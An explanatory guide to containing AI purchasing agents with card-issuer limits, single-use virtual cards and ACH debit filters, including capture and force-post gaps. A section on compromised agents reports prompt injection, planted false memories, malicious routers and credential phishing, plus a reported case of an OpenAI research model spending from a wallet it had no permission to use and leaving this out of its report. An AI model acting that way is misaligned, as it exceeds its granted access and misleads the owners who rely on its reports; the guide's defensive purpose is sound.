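# Using bank and payment-network permission controls to contain AI agents

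## How payment limits work and what a compromised agent is

An AI agent is software that takes actions, such as buying or paying, without a person doing each step. To pay, it needs a credential that a merchant or bank will accept, such as a card number, a login, or an access token, which is a string that proves software may act for a user. Banks, card issuers and payment networks already sell limits on these credentials. For example, a company can order a card that works only at airlines and hotels, or tell its bank to reject requests to collect money from its account. The bank applies the same rules whether the payer is careful, mistaken or dishonest, so these limits may help contain an agent whose reasoning nobody can fully check.

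An owner can also put an instruction such as "never spend more than $200" in the agent's prompt, the text from which the underlying language model works. The model complies most of the time, but only the model enforces the rule. If it misreads the rule, or someone persuades it that the rule does not apply, nothing else stops the payment. A limit can instead be held by the card's issuer, the bank or company that provides the card and approves or declines its charges. The issuer's computers compare each charge with a stored number, and arguments put to the agent do not affect that comparison. Irish Tech News' *The risks related to AI Agent Wallets* advises anyone choosing a wallet for an agent to check that the limit is set in the payment infrastructure and not in the model's prompt.

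The running example here is a small company whose agent buys office supplies and software. The owner wants it to spend no more than $200 on one purchase and $2,000 in a month, and does not want to approve each order. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce by agents, describes four levels of autonomy for financial agents. This agent is roughly at the third: it buys on its own within set constraints, and people review its work from time to time. *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the financial technology firm Mercury now issues cards directly to agents, so they need not borrow an employee's. *Issuing for agents*, a guide from Stripe, a payments company that lets businesses create their own cards, shows how to put a monthly limit and a per-purchase limit on the same card. The owner could therefore set both limits,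 and ten $200 purchases would use up the monthly one.

### Intention, authorization and settlement

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) divides an agent's payment into three layers. In the first, the agent interprets what the user wants, searches, compares offers and produces a structured request. In the second, fixed rules decide whether the request may go ahead. In the third, settlement, the payment system moves the money with legal finality.

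Davidovic and Tourpe separate the layers because a language model and a payment system work in incompatible ways. A model draws its output from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different purchases. A payment system has to treat identical instructions identically, and an auditor or a court has to be able to reconstruct what it did. They argue that making the model more predictable does not solve this, because a predictable model still gives no guarantee about any single transaction. They would therefore keep the adaptive reasoning in the first layer and have the second block anything that breaks its rules. People still write those rules, so the second layer works only as well as the numbers and names they enter.

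The paper proposes the layers as a design principle, not as a description of existing systems. The steps in card payments and bank transfers fit this principle unevenly.

### A card purchase, step by step

Suppose the agent orders $180 of printer toner from an online shop. *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing* (2011), a US Federal Reserve rule, describes five parties to such a purchase: the cardholder (here the company, with the agent entering the number), the merchant, the merchant's bank or "acquirer", the card network and the issuer. The shop sends its acquirer an authorization request for a specific dollar amount, and the acquirer passes it through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks, among other things, that the account holds enough money and that nobody has reported the card lost or stolen. Its answer returns to the shop by the same path, usually within seconds.

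The owner's limits apply while the issuer has the request. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* gives the order of events for cards created through Stripe. Stripe first checks that the balance behind the card is sufficient, that the card is active and that the spending controls allow the charge. If any check fails, Stripe declines the charge. If all pass and the company has connected its own server, Stripe forwards the request to that server and waits two seconds for a yes or a no. If the company hasn't connected a server, Stripe approves the charge at this point.

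Authorization moves no money, according to Stripe's *Card authorization explained*. Stripe sets aside $180 of the company's balance until the shop collects it, cancels the authorization or lets it lapse. Collection is a separate step called capture. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, capture normally happens within 24 hours of approval, although hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days. The hold then ends and the money leaves the company's balance. The amount sometimes differs from the one approved, and Stripe does not check the spending controls again.

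Authorization and capture can happen separately in this way because some card payments use separate messages for authorization and clearing (the exchange of final payment details between the banks). The Federal Reserve explains that debit cards that use a PIN combine the two in a single message, whereas signature debit cards run on the credit card infrastructure and send two. The issuer uses the clearing information to charge the cardholder's account. At the end of each day, the network adds up the clearing messages and tells each bank what it owes or is due. The banks then settle among themselves, and the acquirer credits the shop, less a fee.

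In the IMF note's terms, the issuer's check belongs to the second layer and the transfer between banks belongs to the third. Capture doesn't fit clearly into either layer. Davidovic and Tourpe describe the third layer as executing an approved instruction without modification, but a capture can differ from what the issuer approved.

### A bank push and a bank pull

Transfers between US bank accounts often go through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that handles payments in batches. *How ACH Works*, a guide from Nacha, the body that governs the network, notes that ACH, unlike most payment networks, can both push money (the payer's side sends it) and pull money (the payee's side collects it).

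Pushes and pulls involve the same parties. The originator starts a transfer by sending an instruction to its bank. One of two operators, the Federal Reserve or The Clearing House, sorts the instructions and passes each one to a receiving bank, which posts the transfer to the account of its customer, the receiver. NCUA's *Automated Clearing House*, guidance from the regulator of US credit unions, stresses that the data always flows from originator to receiver. In a pull, the money moves the other way, so the "receiver" pays.

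As an example of a push, suppose the company owes a furniture supplier $190 and the agent arranges an ACH transfer. The company is the originator. It instructs its bank, which sends the entry to the operator. The operator forwards the entry to the supplier's bank, which credits the supplier. Nacha's *How ACH Payments Work* gives the example of wages, where the employer is the originator and each employee is a receiver. In a push, money leaves the company's account only if someone with access to the account gives the instruction, so the important control is the one over that access.

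A pull needs no instruction from the company to its bank. Suppose the agent signs up for accounting software at $150 a month and agrees to pay by direct debit. The software vendor is now the originator, and each month it asks its own bank to collect the payment, with no further action by the agent. The request goes through the operator to the company's bank, which takes $150 from the company's account.

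The collecting side is mostly responsible for making sure a debit is authorized. The originator must obtain authorization and, under the rules Nacha summarizes, produce proof of it within 10 days of a request. The originator's bank is responsible for the valid authorization of every debit it processes, according to the NCUA, which calls that bank the gatekeeper of the network. The five steps the NCUA describes do not include the payer's bank checking the authorization before it posts the debit. Businesses also get less protection than consumers. A consumer's authorization must be in writing or similarly authenticated, with clear terms, while two businesses need only have an agreement, whose contents the rules leave almost entirely open. An originator must give a consumer, but not a company, 10 days' notice of a changed amount.

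| | Card purchase | ACH push | ACH pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the payment | The shop, using the company's card details | The company | The software vendor |
| Payer's institution | Issuer | Originating bank | Receiving bank |
| Payee's institution | Acquirer | Receiving bank | Originating bank |
| Between them | Card network | ACH operator | ACH operator |
| Where the payer's institution can refuse | At the authorization request | Before it sends the entry | When the debit arrives, if a rule is in place |

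Whichever route the money takes, the institutions check a credential or an instruction and cannot tell whether the owner wanted the purchase. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Is Financial Services Ready for Agentic Payments?* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the fact that authorization still relies on proof that a person approved a transaction at a specific moment. In the survey behind that article, 65% of the practitioners who responded predicted that payments by agents would require an entirely new model of authorization, but the company with the toner order has to work with the checks that exist now.

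### Four ways an agent stops serving its owner

A compromised agent is one that no longer serves its owner. The term covers four situations that call for different responses, even when the payment looks the same to the issuer.

The agent may be deceived by what it reads, usually through prompt injection, which is text placed in material such as a web page that changes what the agent does. This works because a language model takes in its owner's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the new assistants as blurring the line between data and code, and adds that OpenClaw, a popular agent, is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life. The deception can last beyond a single page. Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* (2025) reports that researchers at Princeton University and the Sentient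 Foundation planted false memories in agents built on a platform called ElizaOS, and found that these could lead to cryptocurrency transfers the user had not intended. A deceived agent may still be trying to help its owner, but it has a false picture of what the owner wants.

In the second situation, an attacker takes over the agent and controls its actions directly. Many agents reach their language model through a router, an outside service that relays messages between the two. Francis reports in *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* that University of California researchers found that a malicious router can insert code into the commands an agent carries out, and that one documented case resulted in a real transfer out of a researcher's wallet. Better judgment in the model is little help here, because the router can alter a sensible answer after the model gives it.

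A thief may also steal the agent's credentials without taking over the agent. Okta's *Phishing the agent* describes a test in which an agent gave away an access token it held. Okta sells identity software and so has an interest in the problem, but it also reports that models built on Anthropic's Claude often detected the danger, and that one refused to expose credentials it held. The owner can stop a deceived agent, and usually a hijacked one, by switching it off, but a thief with a copied card number can keep using it from another computer until the issuer cancels the card.

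The last possibility is an agent that acts against its owner with no outsider involved. On June 26, 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI was working on a crypto trading app and needed tokens to pay the fees on a test network. When it failed to get free ones, it used a funded wallet that it had no permission to touch (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). The tokens had little real-world value. The model also left the spending out of its report (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*), which may matter more to an owner. A company that learns about purchases only from the agent's own summaries would have missed this spending, whereas an issuer records transactions whether or not the agent reports them.

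The incidents with ElizaOS, the router and the OpenAI model all involved cryptocurrency wallets, where whoever controls the keys can usually send money without an issuer's approval. The incidents are good evidence that agents go wrong in these ways, but no evidence that a card limit would have failed. An issuer's $200 limit would apply to a $900 charge in all four situations.

### Five questions for every control

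Whether a particular control contains a compromised agent depends on details that product names tend to hide. Five questions bring them out:

1. Where does enforcement happen?
2. Who can change the control?
3. What information does it receive: the amount, the payee, the item, the purpose?
4. At which step of the payment does it apply?
5. What happens when the check fails or times out?

Payment limits can be enforced in the agent's prompt, in the software that runs the agent, on a server belonging to the company, or at the bank or issuer. A hijacker who controls the agent's software also controls its prompt. The company's server counts as outside the agent only if the agent cannot log in to it.

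Even a well-placed limit won't contain an agent that can change it. In tests at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine out of ten frontier models (the most capable ones available) bypassed policies set by users and lifted spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). The same weakness can appear at an issuer. Stripe lets a business change or remove a card's limits at any time, using the account's secret key. If the company stores that key where its purchasing agent can read it, the agent can raise the $200 limit. Stripe's guide also suggests having agents watch budgets and freeze suspicious cards, and agents with the right permissions can create new cards. These jobs are useful, but they should go to something other than the purchasing agent, with separate credentials.

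A card authorization request usually doesn't show what the agent is buying. The sample request in Stripe's guide contains the amount and the merchant's name, city, country and category code (a four-digit number for its line of business), but no list of goods or reason for the purchase. If an agent meant to buy $180 of toner orders $180 of headphones from the same shop, the request looks the same. An agent can therefore stay within a card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority, a problem raised in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026). The company can close part of this gap by attaching notes to each card, such as an order number and the one merchant it expects, and having its own server compare them with the request. This confirms the merchant but not the goods.

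Whether a control prevents a loss or only records it depends on when it acts. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which an accounting agent found a corrupted record and kept trying to repair it. The agent made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. This was a malfunction and not a compromise, because there was no attacker and the agent was only trying to finish its task. Churchill recommends a ceiling that halts spending rather than a dashboard that only reports it, which suits both malfunctions and compromises. A per-purchase card limit might not have stopped the spending, because a service that bills for usage lets the debt build up before it charges any card.

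Owners tend to skip the fifth question, which concerns what happens when something breaks. If the company's server does not answer within two seconds, Stripe approves or declines the purchase according to a setting the company chose in advance. Approving keeps purchases moving but skips the server's check. Declining prevents unchecked purchases but also blocks legitimate orders. The argument for approving has some force in large payment operations, where Davidovic and Tourpe warn that waiting for human approval can strain liquidity and that a badly designed stop mechanism can become a single point of failure. For a company buying toner, declining means a late delivery. If the company chooses to approve on a timeout, the $200 and $2,000 limits still apply, because Stripe checks them before it contacts the server. If Stripe itself fails, the card network answers in its place for customers with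 their own range of card numbers and a backup configuration, using the rules in that configuration.

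## Issuing a virtual card with a spending cap

A virtual card is a card number, expiry date and security code without a plastic card. An agent can enter these details at an online checkout, and the issuer applies the rules the owner has set for the card. The owner of the toner-buying company has to decide how many cards to create, how much to allow on each, where they should work, when they should stop working, and whether the company's own server should check each purchase.

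### One card for each agent or task

Stripe suggests that a business give each agent its own virtual card. If the purchasing agent shares a card with the office manager, the owner can't freeze the agent's spending without freezing the manager's, and the transaction record doesn't show which of them bought what. The owner can also create a new card for each task, which limits what a thief can do with any one number but leaves the owner with more cards to create, track and close.

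More cards can also put more money at risk, since ten cards with a $2,000 monthly limit each would allow $20,000 a month. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, the owner can avoid this by setting limits on a cardholder (the person or company in whose name Stripe issues the cards) as well as on each card. A cardholder's limits cover all of that cardholder's cards together. In the running example, the $2,000 limit belongs on the cardholder and the $200 limit on each card. A replacement card also carries over the spending of the card it replaces, so replacing a lost card does not reset the month's allowance.

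These limits hold only if the agent cannot change them or create a new cardholder. According to Stripe's *API permissions reference*, a business can create restricted keys that allow only the requests it chooses. If the purchasing agent needs a key, that key should have no permission to create or change cards or cardholders.

### Caps on each purchase and each period

A per-purchase cap blocks one large charge, and a periodic cap blocks a long series of small ones. If the owner sets no limits on a new card, Stripe caps spending at $500 a day. As Stripe words the rule, setting any limit removes that default, so a card with only the $200 per-purchase limit has no daily or monthly cap. Stripe also limits every authorization to $10,000. The owner cannot change that amount but can ask Stripe support to remove the limit.

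Stripe's daily and monthly spending periods begin at midnight UTC, which is early evening in New York. With a $2,000 monthly cap, a compromised agent could spend $2,000 in the last minutes of one month and another $2,000 in the first minutes of the next. Adding a $400 daily cap would reduce the combined total to $800, but it would also hold up legitimate orders on a busy day.

*Velocity controls*, documentation from Cross River, a US bank that issues cards for other companies, describes a daily limit that covers the previous 24 hours, so the whole allowance never comes back at once. Cross River also lets customers cap the number of purchases and the total over a card's lifetime. A lifetime cap suits a card for one task. Fluz's *Create Single Use Virtual Cards* recommends one for single-use cards because a daily or monthly limit refreshes, which makes the card usable again if anyone unlocks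 it later.

### Categories, merchants and countries

Stripe lets the owner either allow only listed merchant categories or block listed categories and allow the rest. An allow list is safer for an agent with a narrow job, because the owner does not have to predict every kind of shop someone might steer the agent to. But it causes more failed purchases, because a supplier's category code may not be the one the owner expects.

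A category code identifies the merchant's type of business, so an office supply shop sends the same code for toner, headphones and gift cards. The issuer doesn't check the code against the purchase. Mercury's *Column N.A. Commercial Debit Card Agreement* (2024) allows the bank to rely on merchants and the card network for the category. A category rule can block an agent's purchases at casinos and jewelers, but it can't restrict the agent to buying toner. To check what the agent bought, someone has to compare the order with the shop's receipt, usually after the payment.

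Category spending limits can mislead an owner who reads them quickly. At Stripe, a limit of $500 a month on software leaves every other category open unless the owner also sets an allow or block list. According to *Card controls* (2025), a guide from Checkout.com, another card issuer, a €500 limit that lists two categories applies to each separately, so the card can spend €1,000 in total. Checkout.com also combines allow lists. If one rule lets a group of cards work at airlines and hotels, and the owner then gives one of those cards a rule allowing taxis, that card works at all three, even if the owner meant to restrict it to taxis.

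A merchant rule is tighter than a category rule. Checkout.com's customers can limit a card to listed merchant identifiers, the numbers that card systems use for individual merchants. Stripe offers the same control only in a private preview, so a business has to request access. According to Mercury's launch announcement for its new expense product, a company can restrict merchants by name or by category code. If the agent buys from three regular suppliers, a merchant rule removes most of the places where a deceived agent or a thief could spend the money. The agent then can't use a new supplier until someone adds that supplier to the list, and the rule doesn't control which goods the agent buys from the original three.

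Country rules similarly block shops abroad, but they can also block a familiar merchant that processes payments in another country. Mercury's debit card agreement counts such a purchase as foreign even when the customer makes it online in the United States. An owner who allows only US merchants will probably have an occasional payment to a software vendor declined.

### Single use and expiry

Stripe can cancel a virtual card automatically after a set number of payments, as Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* explains. If the owner sets that number to one, the card stops working after the toner purchase, so a thief who later copies its details cannot use them and the shop cannot get approval for a second order. The rule does not limit the size of a payment, so the card still needs the $200 cap.

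Issuers differ on which events use up a single-use card. Many shops test a card with a charge of $1 or less that they never collect. Stripe does not count these tests or declined requests, but it approves only one test per single-use card. Under Mercury's stricter *Patriot Bank, N.A. IO Charge Card Agreement* (2026), the card closes at the first request for more than zero, whether or not the issuer approves it. A $1 test can therefore close a Mercury card before the agent has bought anything, but a compromised agent gets no second attempt. The card service Privacy closes a card after the first successful authorization above $1, according to *Single-Use Cards*.

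Spendesk, which provides company expense cards, warns that a test charge and the real charge can together exceed the card's balance, and recommends a slightly higher budget. For a $180 order, a $200 cap leaves enough room. Spendesk also says single-use cards do not suit subscriptions, so the agent would need a separate card for those, with a monthly cap just above the price.

A person or program has to create a new card for every order. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a wallet in which a person approves a purchase and the agent then receives a one-time card or a Shared Payment Token, a credential limited to one seller. The owner in the example does not want to approve each order, so a separate program could create a $200 single-use card whenever the agent submits an order. The program would use a key that the agent cannot read, and it should refuse to create a card if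 too many are already open.

An expiry date may not stop recurring charges. Stripe permits them on expired cards, and tells owners to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder to stop them. Replacing the card may not help either. Mercury's debit card agreement, for example, allows the bank to send the new number and expiry date to a merchant that charges the card regularly. If the agent signs up for a $90 monthly service, the charges can therefore continue long after the card expires, and the reliable way to stop them is to cancel both the card and the service with the merchant. Expiry is more useful for unused cards. Spendesk's single-use cards expire 15 days after someone opens the card details, so a forgotten card does not stay available for years.

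### Checking each purchase in real time

A company that connects its own server to Stripe can run checks that the fixed rules cannot. Stripe suggests checking that the merchant fits the agent's task, that the amount fits the order's budget, and that the agent has not attempted an unusual number of purchases in a short time. Stripe also gives the server a fraud risk score.

If the server misses the default two-second deadline, Stripe approves or declines the request based on the card's default rules and the company's timeout setting. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* describes an alternative in public preview, Autopilot, which applies rules agreed in advance when the server misses the deadline or sends an invalid response.

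This fallback can hide a broken check, because purchases keep going through during an outage and the list of approved purchases looks normal. Stripe advises companies to look at the recorded reason for each decision, which shows timeouts and errors, rather than judge the connection by approvals alone. An owner who relies on the server to contain an agent should therefore choose to decline purchases on a timeout. Other issuers allow even less time to respond; Slash's default is 1.5 seconds.

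### Charges that exceed or lack an approval

None of these rules applies at capture. Stripe also ignores the card's status then, and the capture of an approved charge always succeeds.

The final charge may exceed the approved amount because a restaurant adds a tip or a supplier makes a mistake. In an example from Stripe, a merchant gets approval for $75 and collects $92, an increase of about 23%. Mercury says in its help page for personal debit cards that a merchant can raise the final amount by up to 20% before the system automatically blocks it. Stripe's example exceeds that limit, so 20% is not a ceiling for every card. A 20% increase would raise the cost of a $200 order to $240 without any change to the card's cap.

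The rules can still block some increases. A hotel that has approval for $100 and wants another $20 for room service can send a second request, called an incremental authorization. The company's server also receives this request and can decline it, leaving the original $100 approved. An increase escapes the rules when the merchant adds it at capture instead.

A merchant can also collect money without approval, which card companies call a force capture or force post. Procurify's *Spending card (negative balance)*, a help page from a purchasing software company whose cards run on Stripe, gives the example of a purchase on a plane. The payment terminal is offline during the flight, so it can't request approval, and the charge arrives after landing. Procurify adds that some merchants capture a charge even after a decline, and that customers can't block these captures because some are legitimate.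 Mercury says governments and utilities use force posts most often.

A single-use card can still be charged more than once. In Stripe's example, a $15 approval cancels the card, but the merchant then sends a $5 force post. Network rules require Stripe to process it, so the merchant receives $20. The owner can dispute the extra $5 afterwards. An agent can't normally create a force post itself, because the merchant has to send it. The risk comes from careless or dishonest merchants, and a deceived agent is more likely than a careful buyer to give its card details to one.

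### How far approvals can exceed the monthly cap

The monthly cap can be exceeded even before any capture takes place. Stripe checks each purchase against the card's total spending so far, but it updates that total on a best-effort basis and warns of delays of up to 30 seconds. During a delay the total is too low, so Stripe can approve purchases that exceed the cap.

Suppose the agent has spent its full $2,000 monthly limit, but Stripe's total still shows $1,800. If ten more $200 orders arrive before the total updates, Stripe approves them all, because each one appears to bring spending only to $2,000. The agent has then spent $4,000, twice its limit. The excess is at most the number of purchases approved after the limit is reached, multiplied by the per-purchase cap. With a $50 per-purchase cap, ten such approvals would exceed the monthly limit by at most $500.

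An agent that clicks through one checkout page at a time would struggle to place ten orders in 30 seconds, but several copies working in parallel could do it, as could a thief with a script. Stripe does not publish a maximum number of approvals for this window, and "best effort" does not guarantee that the delay stays within 30 seconds. The $2,000 figure is therefore an example based on ten orders, not an upper limit.

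The company's server can close most of this gap. It receives each request before Stripe approves the charge, so it can keep its own running total and decline any order that would take spending past $2,000. It must add each amount to the total as soon as it approves the order, and handle simultaneous requests one at a time. Otherwise it could approve orders that together exceed the cap, as Stripe can. Stripe must also decline the charge if the server doesn't respond in time.

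Single-use cards also limit spending. If the program that creates them never leaves more than two open, an agent placing a burst of orders can get approval for at most about $400, whatever the monthly total shows.

### What a small balance adds

Many Stripe cards draw on money that the business has paid in beforehand. Stripe's *Issuing balance* describes this money as a fund for card spending, separate from the company's earnings and payouts.

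Stripe checks the balance before it approves a purchase and sets the amount aside at once, so the balance is a useful second cap. If the owner keeps $500 in it instead of the full $2,000, two $200 orders leave only $100, and Stripe declines a third. Stripe documents a delay for its spending totals but none for the balance, so the balance should still stop a burst of orders that gets past the monthly cap. A smaller balance means more frequent top-ups and more failed purchases. In the United States, a top-up from an outside bank account can take up to five business days, but a transfer from the company's main Stripe balance is instant. Stripe can send an email when the balance falls below a chosen amount.

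The refill process needs the same protection as the card limit. If a program tops up the balance whenever it runs low, each refill exposes another $500, so total losses depend on how often the program runs. The purchasing agent should have no access to that program or its key. Other cards on the account draw on the same balance, so a compromised agent could also use up money meant for employees.

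However, a small balance does not stop captures. If the two $200 orders each cost 20% more at capture, they take $480 of the $500. A $150 force capture would then leave the company owing $130. Procurify tells customers with a negative balance to top up the balance or close the card. When a business runs cards for other businesses through Stripe, a capture without an approval still goes through if one of those businesses lacks the money, and the business that runs the cards covers the shortfall.

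Old approvals can cause a similar shortfall. If a merchant waits too long to capture a charge, Stripe releases its hold on the money, but the merchant can still capture the charge later. By then the agent may have spent the same $200 on something else.

Some accounts have no prepaid balance to limit spending. Stripe is testing an arrangement called postfunding, in which a business runs up a negative balance and pays later. With charge cards, the issuer also extends credit and collects afterwards. An owner who wants the balance to limit spending should first check that the card draws on money already paid in.

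### Freezing a card

If the owner freezes the card after the agent has placed five unexpected $200 orders, the freeze blocks further orders but does not cancel the five approvals. The shops can still collect $1,000. Similarly, under Mercury's debit card agreement, the customer remains liable for charges that post after the card is closed or suspended.

The owner should therefore contact the shops as well as the issuer. If a shop cancels the order before collecting the money, it can void the authorization, and Stripe then returns the held amount to the balance. This is easiest in the first hours, since most shops collect within a day. Once a shop has collected the money, the owner has to ask for a refund or dispute the charge.

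Anyone with a key that can update cards, including an agent, can reactivate a frozen Stripe card, but a canceled card can't be reactivated. If the owner suspects that the agent or a thief has such a key, it is better to cancel the card and then replace the key. A canceled card can still receive refunds for returned goods.

### Mercury's agent cards

Mercury (2026) launched cards for agents on August 11 as part of an expense product called Mercury Spend. The cards address the problem of an agent that can change its own limits. According to Mercury's help page *Agent cards*, an agent can retrieve the number, expiry date and security code of a card that a person has assigned to it. Only a person using Mercury's app can create the card, raise its limit or unfreeze it, and the customer can't turn these restrictions off.

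The card agreement describes card creation slightly differently. It allows software to request agent cards, but Mercury will not issue them until a person approves the request. Under both descriptions, an agent cannot obtain another agent card without a person's approval. However, someone who routinely accepts a purchasing program's requests without checking them carefully could approve more cards than the company needs.

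Mercury's ordinary virtual cards have weaker protection. Mercury's *Issue and manage cards via API* says software can create them and manage their limits. So an agent with the necessary permissions could create one, although Mercury's help page says an agent can't retrieve the full number of any card except an agent card. The owner should still not give the agent's access token permission to manage ordinary cards.

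Mercury's set-up for the running example would also differ from Stripe's. The person who creates an agent card chooses a daily, weekly or monthly limit, and the instructions do not mention a per-purchase limit. A $2,000 monthly limit would allow a single $2,000 purchase. A $200 daily limit would block that purchase, but it would also stop the agent from placing two $150 orders on the same day. Mercury says it plans to add more detailed controls.

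An agent cannot raise its card's limit or get approval for a purchase that would exceed it. In that sense, Mercury's help page is accurate when it says, "The agent can never spend above these limits." But more money than the limit might still leave the account. Mercury's help page for personal debit cards lists three ways a charge can exceed a card's limit: a recurring charge that the customer authorized earlier, a force post, and a final amount above the approved one.

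That page covers a different product, and Mercury may have safeguards on agent cards that it has not described. However, the help page for agent cards says they work like Mercury's other virtual cards except for the agent's access to the card details and the added restrictions, neither of which concerns capture. The agreement for Mercury's charge card also makes the customer responsible for agent transactions that exceed the customer's spending controls, which suggests that such transactions are possible. If a merchant got approval for the full $2,000 and then added 20%, the company would pay $2,400.

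According to the help page, its restrictions cap a customer's exposure at the limits on the agent cards. An owner should treat this as a cap on approvals and leave a margin for later changes.

Mercury's restrictions on access to card details also end once the agent reads them. According to the help page, the details are then stored wherever the agent runs, including on the AI platform behind it. A customer can limit which internet addresses can retrieve the details, but someone who has copied a card number can still use it elsewhere. The spending limit still applies in that case, and a person can freeze the card.

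### How other issuers compare

Unlike Mercury, Meow lets agents issue cards themselves, within controls that the customer configures (*Corporate Cards for AI Agents*, 2026). This suits a business that wants a new card for every order without a person's involvement. But a compromised agent could issue many cards with small limits, so the limit across all cards matters more than the limit on each one. Before using such a service, an owner should check whether it has a total limit and whether the agent can change it. PYMNTS reports that Ramp, another expense company, issues restricted virtual cards that outside agents can use within a company's policies.

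Some issuers, including Cross River and Checkout.com, restart the spending count when someone deletes a limit and creates it again. At Cross River, this is the only way to reset a lifetime total. An agent with permission to delete and create limits could therefore spend the same allowance repeatedly without raising it. The limit would look unchanged, so the owner should also watch for deletions.

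Checkout.com can avoid this problem by placing immutable limits on a card, which the customer can make stricter but cannot loosen or delete. If the lifetime limit is €100, a customer can add a limit of €80 but not one of €150. Even an agent with the customer's full access could not remove such a limit. However, Checkout.com applies these limits itself, so a business cannot create one on its own.

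Changing issuers does not remove the gap at capture. Like Stripe, Cross River states that its limits do not apply to clearing messages, which carry the final payment details. For the company buying toner, Mercury protects better against an agent that tries to change its own limits. Stripe can limit individual purchases more precisely, but the owner has to keep the keys away from the agent.

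## Blocking and filtering bank debits

Card limits do not apply when a vendor collects directly from a bank account, as with the $150 accounting software. To set up that direct debit, the agent gives the vendor the company's account and routing numbers, and anyone else who obtains them may be able to arrange a debit. With a debit block, the company's bank rejects all ACH debits from an account, while a debit filter makes an exception for companies on an approved list.

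Banks use the terms "block", "filter" and "positive pay" inconsistently. Western Alliance Bank's *ACH Positive Pay & Debit Block* uses "debit block" for a service that rejects every debit, and "ACH positive pay" for one that pays pre-approved debits and lets the customer review the rest. Chase's "ACH debit block" can work either way, according to its *Fraud Protection Services to help prevent payments fraud*. Citi offers a block, a filter and positive pay as three services that work together. An owner should therefore ask the bank what happens to a debit from a company that is not on the approved list.

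### How the bank checks a debit

Every ACH debit reaches the payer's bank as a record with fixed fields. Nacha's developer guide, *ACH File Details*, lists these fields, which include the collecting company's name, the amount, and a ten-character company ID that identifies the originator. Debit filters depend on this ID, which the originator's bank assigns.

The *ACH Filter User Guide* (2024) from Fidelity Bank, a smaller bank in North Carolina, explains the comparison in unusual detail. The bank checks whether the company ID on the debit exactly matches an ID on the customer's approved list, and ignores the company's name. If the IDs match, it checks the date and any maximum amount or frequency the customer has set. The bank pays a debit that meets every condition. It pays or returns any other debit according to the account's default setting.

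Suppose the owner lists the software vendor with a maximum of $150 and a monthly frequency. The usual $150 debit passes. A $400 debit fails on the amount, and a second $150 debit in the same month fails on the frequency. These conditions are optional, and if the owner leaves the maximum blank, the vendor can collect any amount. The owner can also add a company from a past transaction. This shortcut fills in that transaction's amount as the maximum but leaves the frequency blank, so Fidelity Bank would then let the company collect the same amount repeatedly.

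Other banks offer fewer conditions. J.P. Morgan's *How to use ACH debit block* describes an optional limit on the size of each debit, set separately for each payee. The instructions mention no limit on frequency, so a vendor with a $150 limit could collect $150 ten times in a month. Jack Henry's *Developer Programs*, documentation from a banking software company, describes a threshold that applies regardless of who is collecting. In its example, the bank accepts debits below $2 and returns larger ones.

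### Exceptions, the daily deadline and the default

A debit that fails the filter is called an exception. Many banks hold exceptions in a queue for part of the day so that the customer can decide whether to pay them. Chase gives customers until 9 p.m. Eastern Time, according to its *ACH Debit Block Go-To Guide*. If nobody decides by then, Chase blocks or pays the debit according to the account's settings. Fidelity Bank does the same at its own cut-off. The deadlines are tight because banks have only a short time to return a debit from a business account.

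The default for debits that nobody reviews matters more than any other setting here. If the default is to return them, an owner who forgets to check the queue may bounce a legitimate payment and have to apologize to the vendor. If the default is to pay them, the filter protects the account only on days when someone checks the queue. An unlisted company that debits the account while the owner is traveling still gets paid, even though the filter sends an email about it.

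The owner may not even get an email alert. At Fidelity Bank, alert rules are separate from payment rules, so an owner can limit alerts to debits above $500. If the account has a pay default, an unlisted company can then collect $190 without triggering an alert. Chase sends alerts four times a day, but only to users who subscribe.

J.P. Morgan turns on manual review when a customer enrolls an account, so the customer can examine even debits from listed payees before they post. Fidelity Bank keeps an override list of companies whose debits customers cannot return. The bank labels these debits "Pay-FI Charge", which suggests they are its own fees, but an owner should ask which companies are on the list.

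### Who may change the list

As with card limits, the agent must not be able to change the filter. At Chase, only the company's primary administrator can enroll in the service. Chase's *Getting started with Check Fraud Protection Services and ACH Debit Block* shows that the administrator can then give other users permission to change the settings, one account at a time. Citi lets a company sort its users into groups and decide which groups may change filters, which may accept or reject exceptions, and which receive notifications. It also offers dual approval, in which a second person confirms a new or changed filter.

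Fidelity Bank has separate permissions for deciding on exceptions and for editing the approved list. Its dual approval covers the decisions. If one user marks a debit for payment and no second user confirms this by the cut-off, the debit goes back to its original status, and the bank returns it if the default is to return debits. The guide's steps for adding a company to the approved list include no second approval, so the owner should give that permission to very few people.

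The purchasing agent should have none of these permissions, even though it knows what it ordered. An agent that has fallen for a fake invoice is likely to recognize the resulting debit as one of its own purchases and approve it.

### What happens when the agent gives out the account number

Suppose a scammer uses a web page to trick the agent into sharing the company's bank details, then poses as a new supplier and tries to collect $900. The company's bank finds no matching ID on the list. If the default is to return unlisted debits, the bank sends this one back unless someone with permission steps in before the deadline. The agent's agreement to the payment doesn't change this. The filter also stops an unlisted collector who copied the account number from the agent's files, even after the owner has switched the agent off.

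Unlike a card limit, a debit filter applies to the entry that collects the money, so a $150 maximum stops a $160 debit.

Returning a debit does not cancel the agreement behind it, so if the agent signed up for a real service, the vendor may still want to be paid. The owner also has to plan for the filter rejecting legitimate billers. Stripe warns that when a customer's bank rejects one of its debits for this reason, it can cause an unexpected dispute, and Stripe may stop accepting that bank account. According to Stripe's *Blocked bank accounts*, the bank may have to confirm in writing that it now allows Stripe's debits before Stripe will accept the account again.

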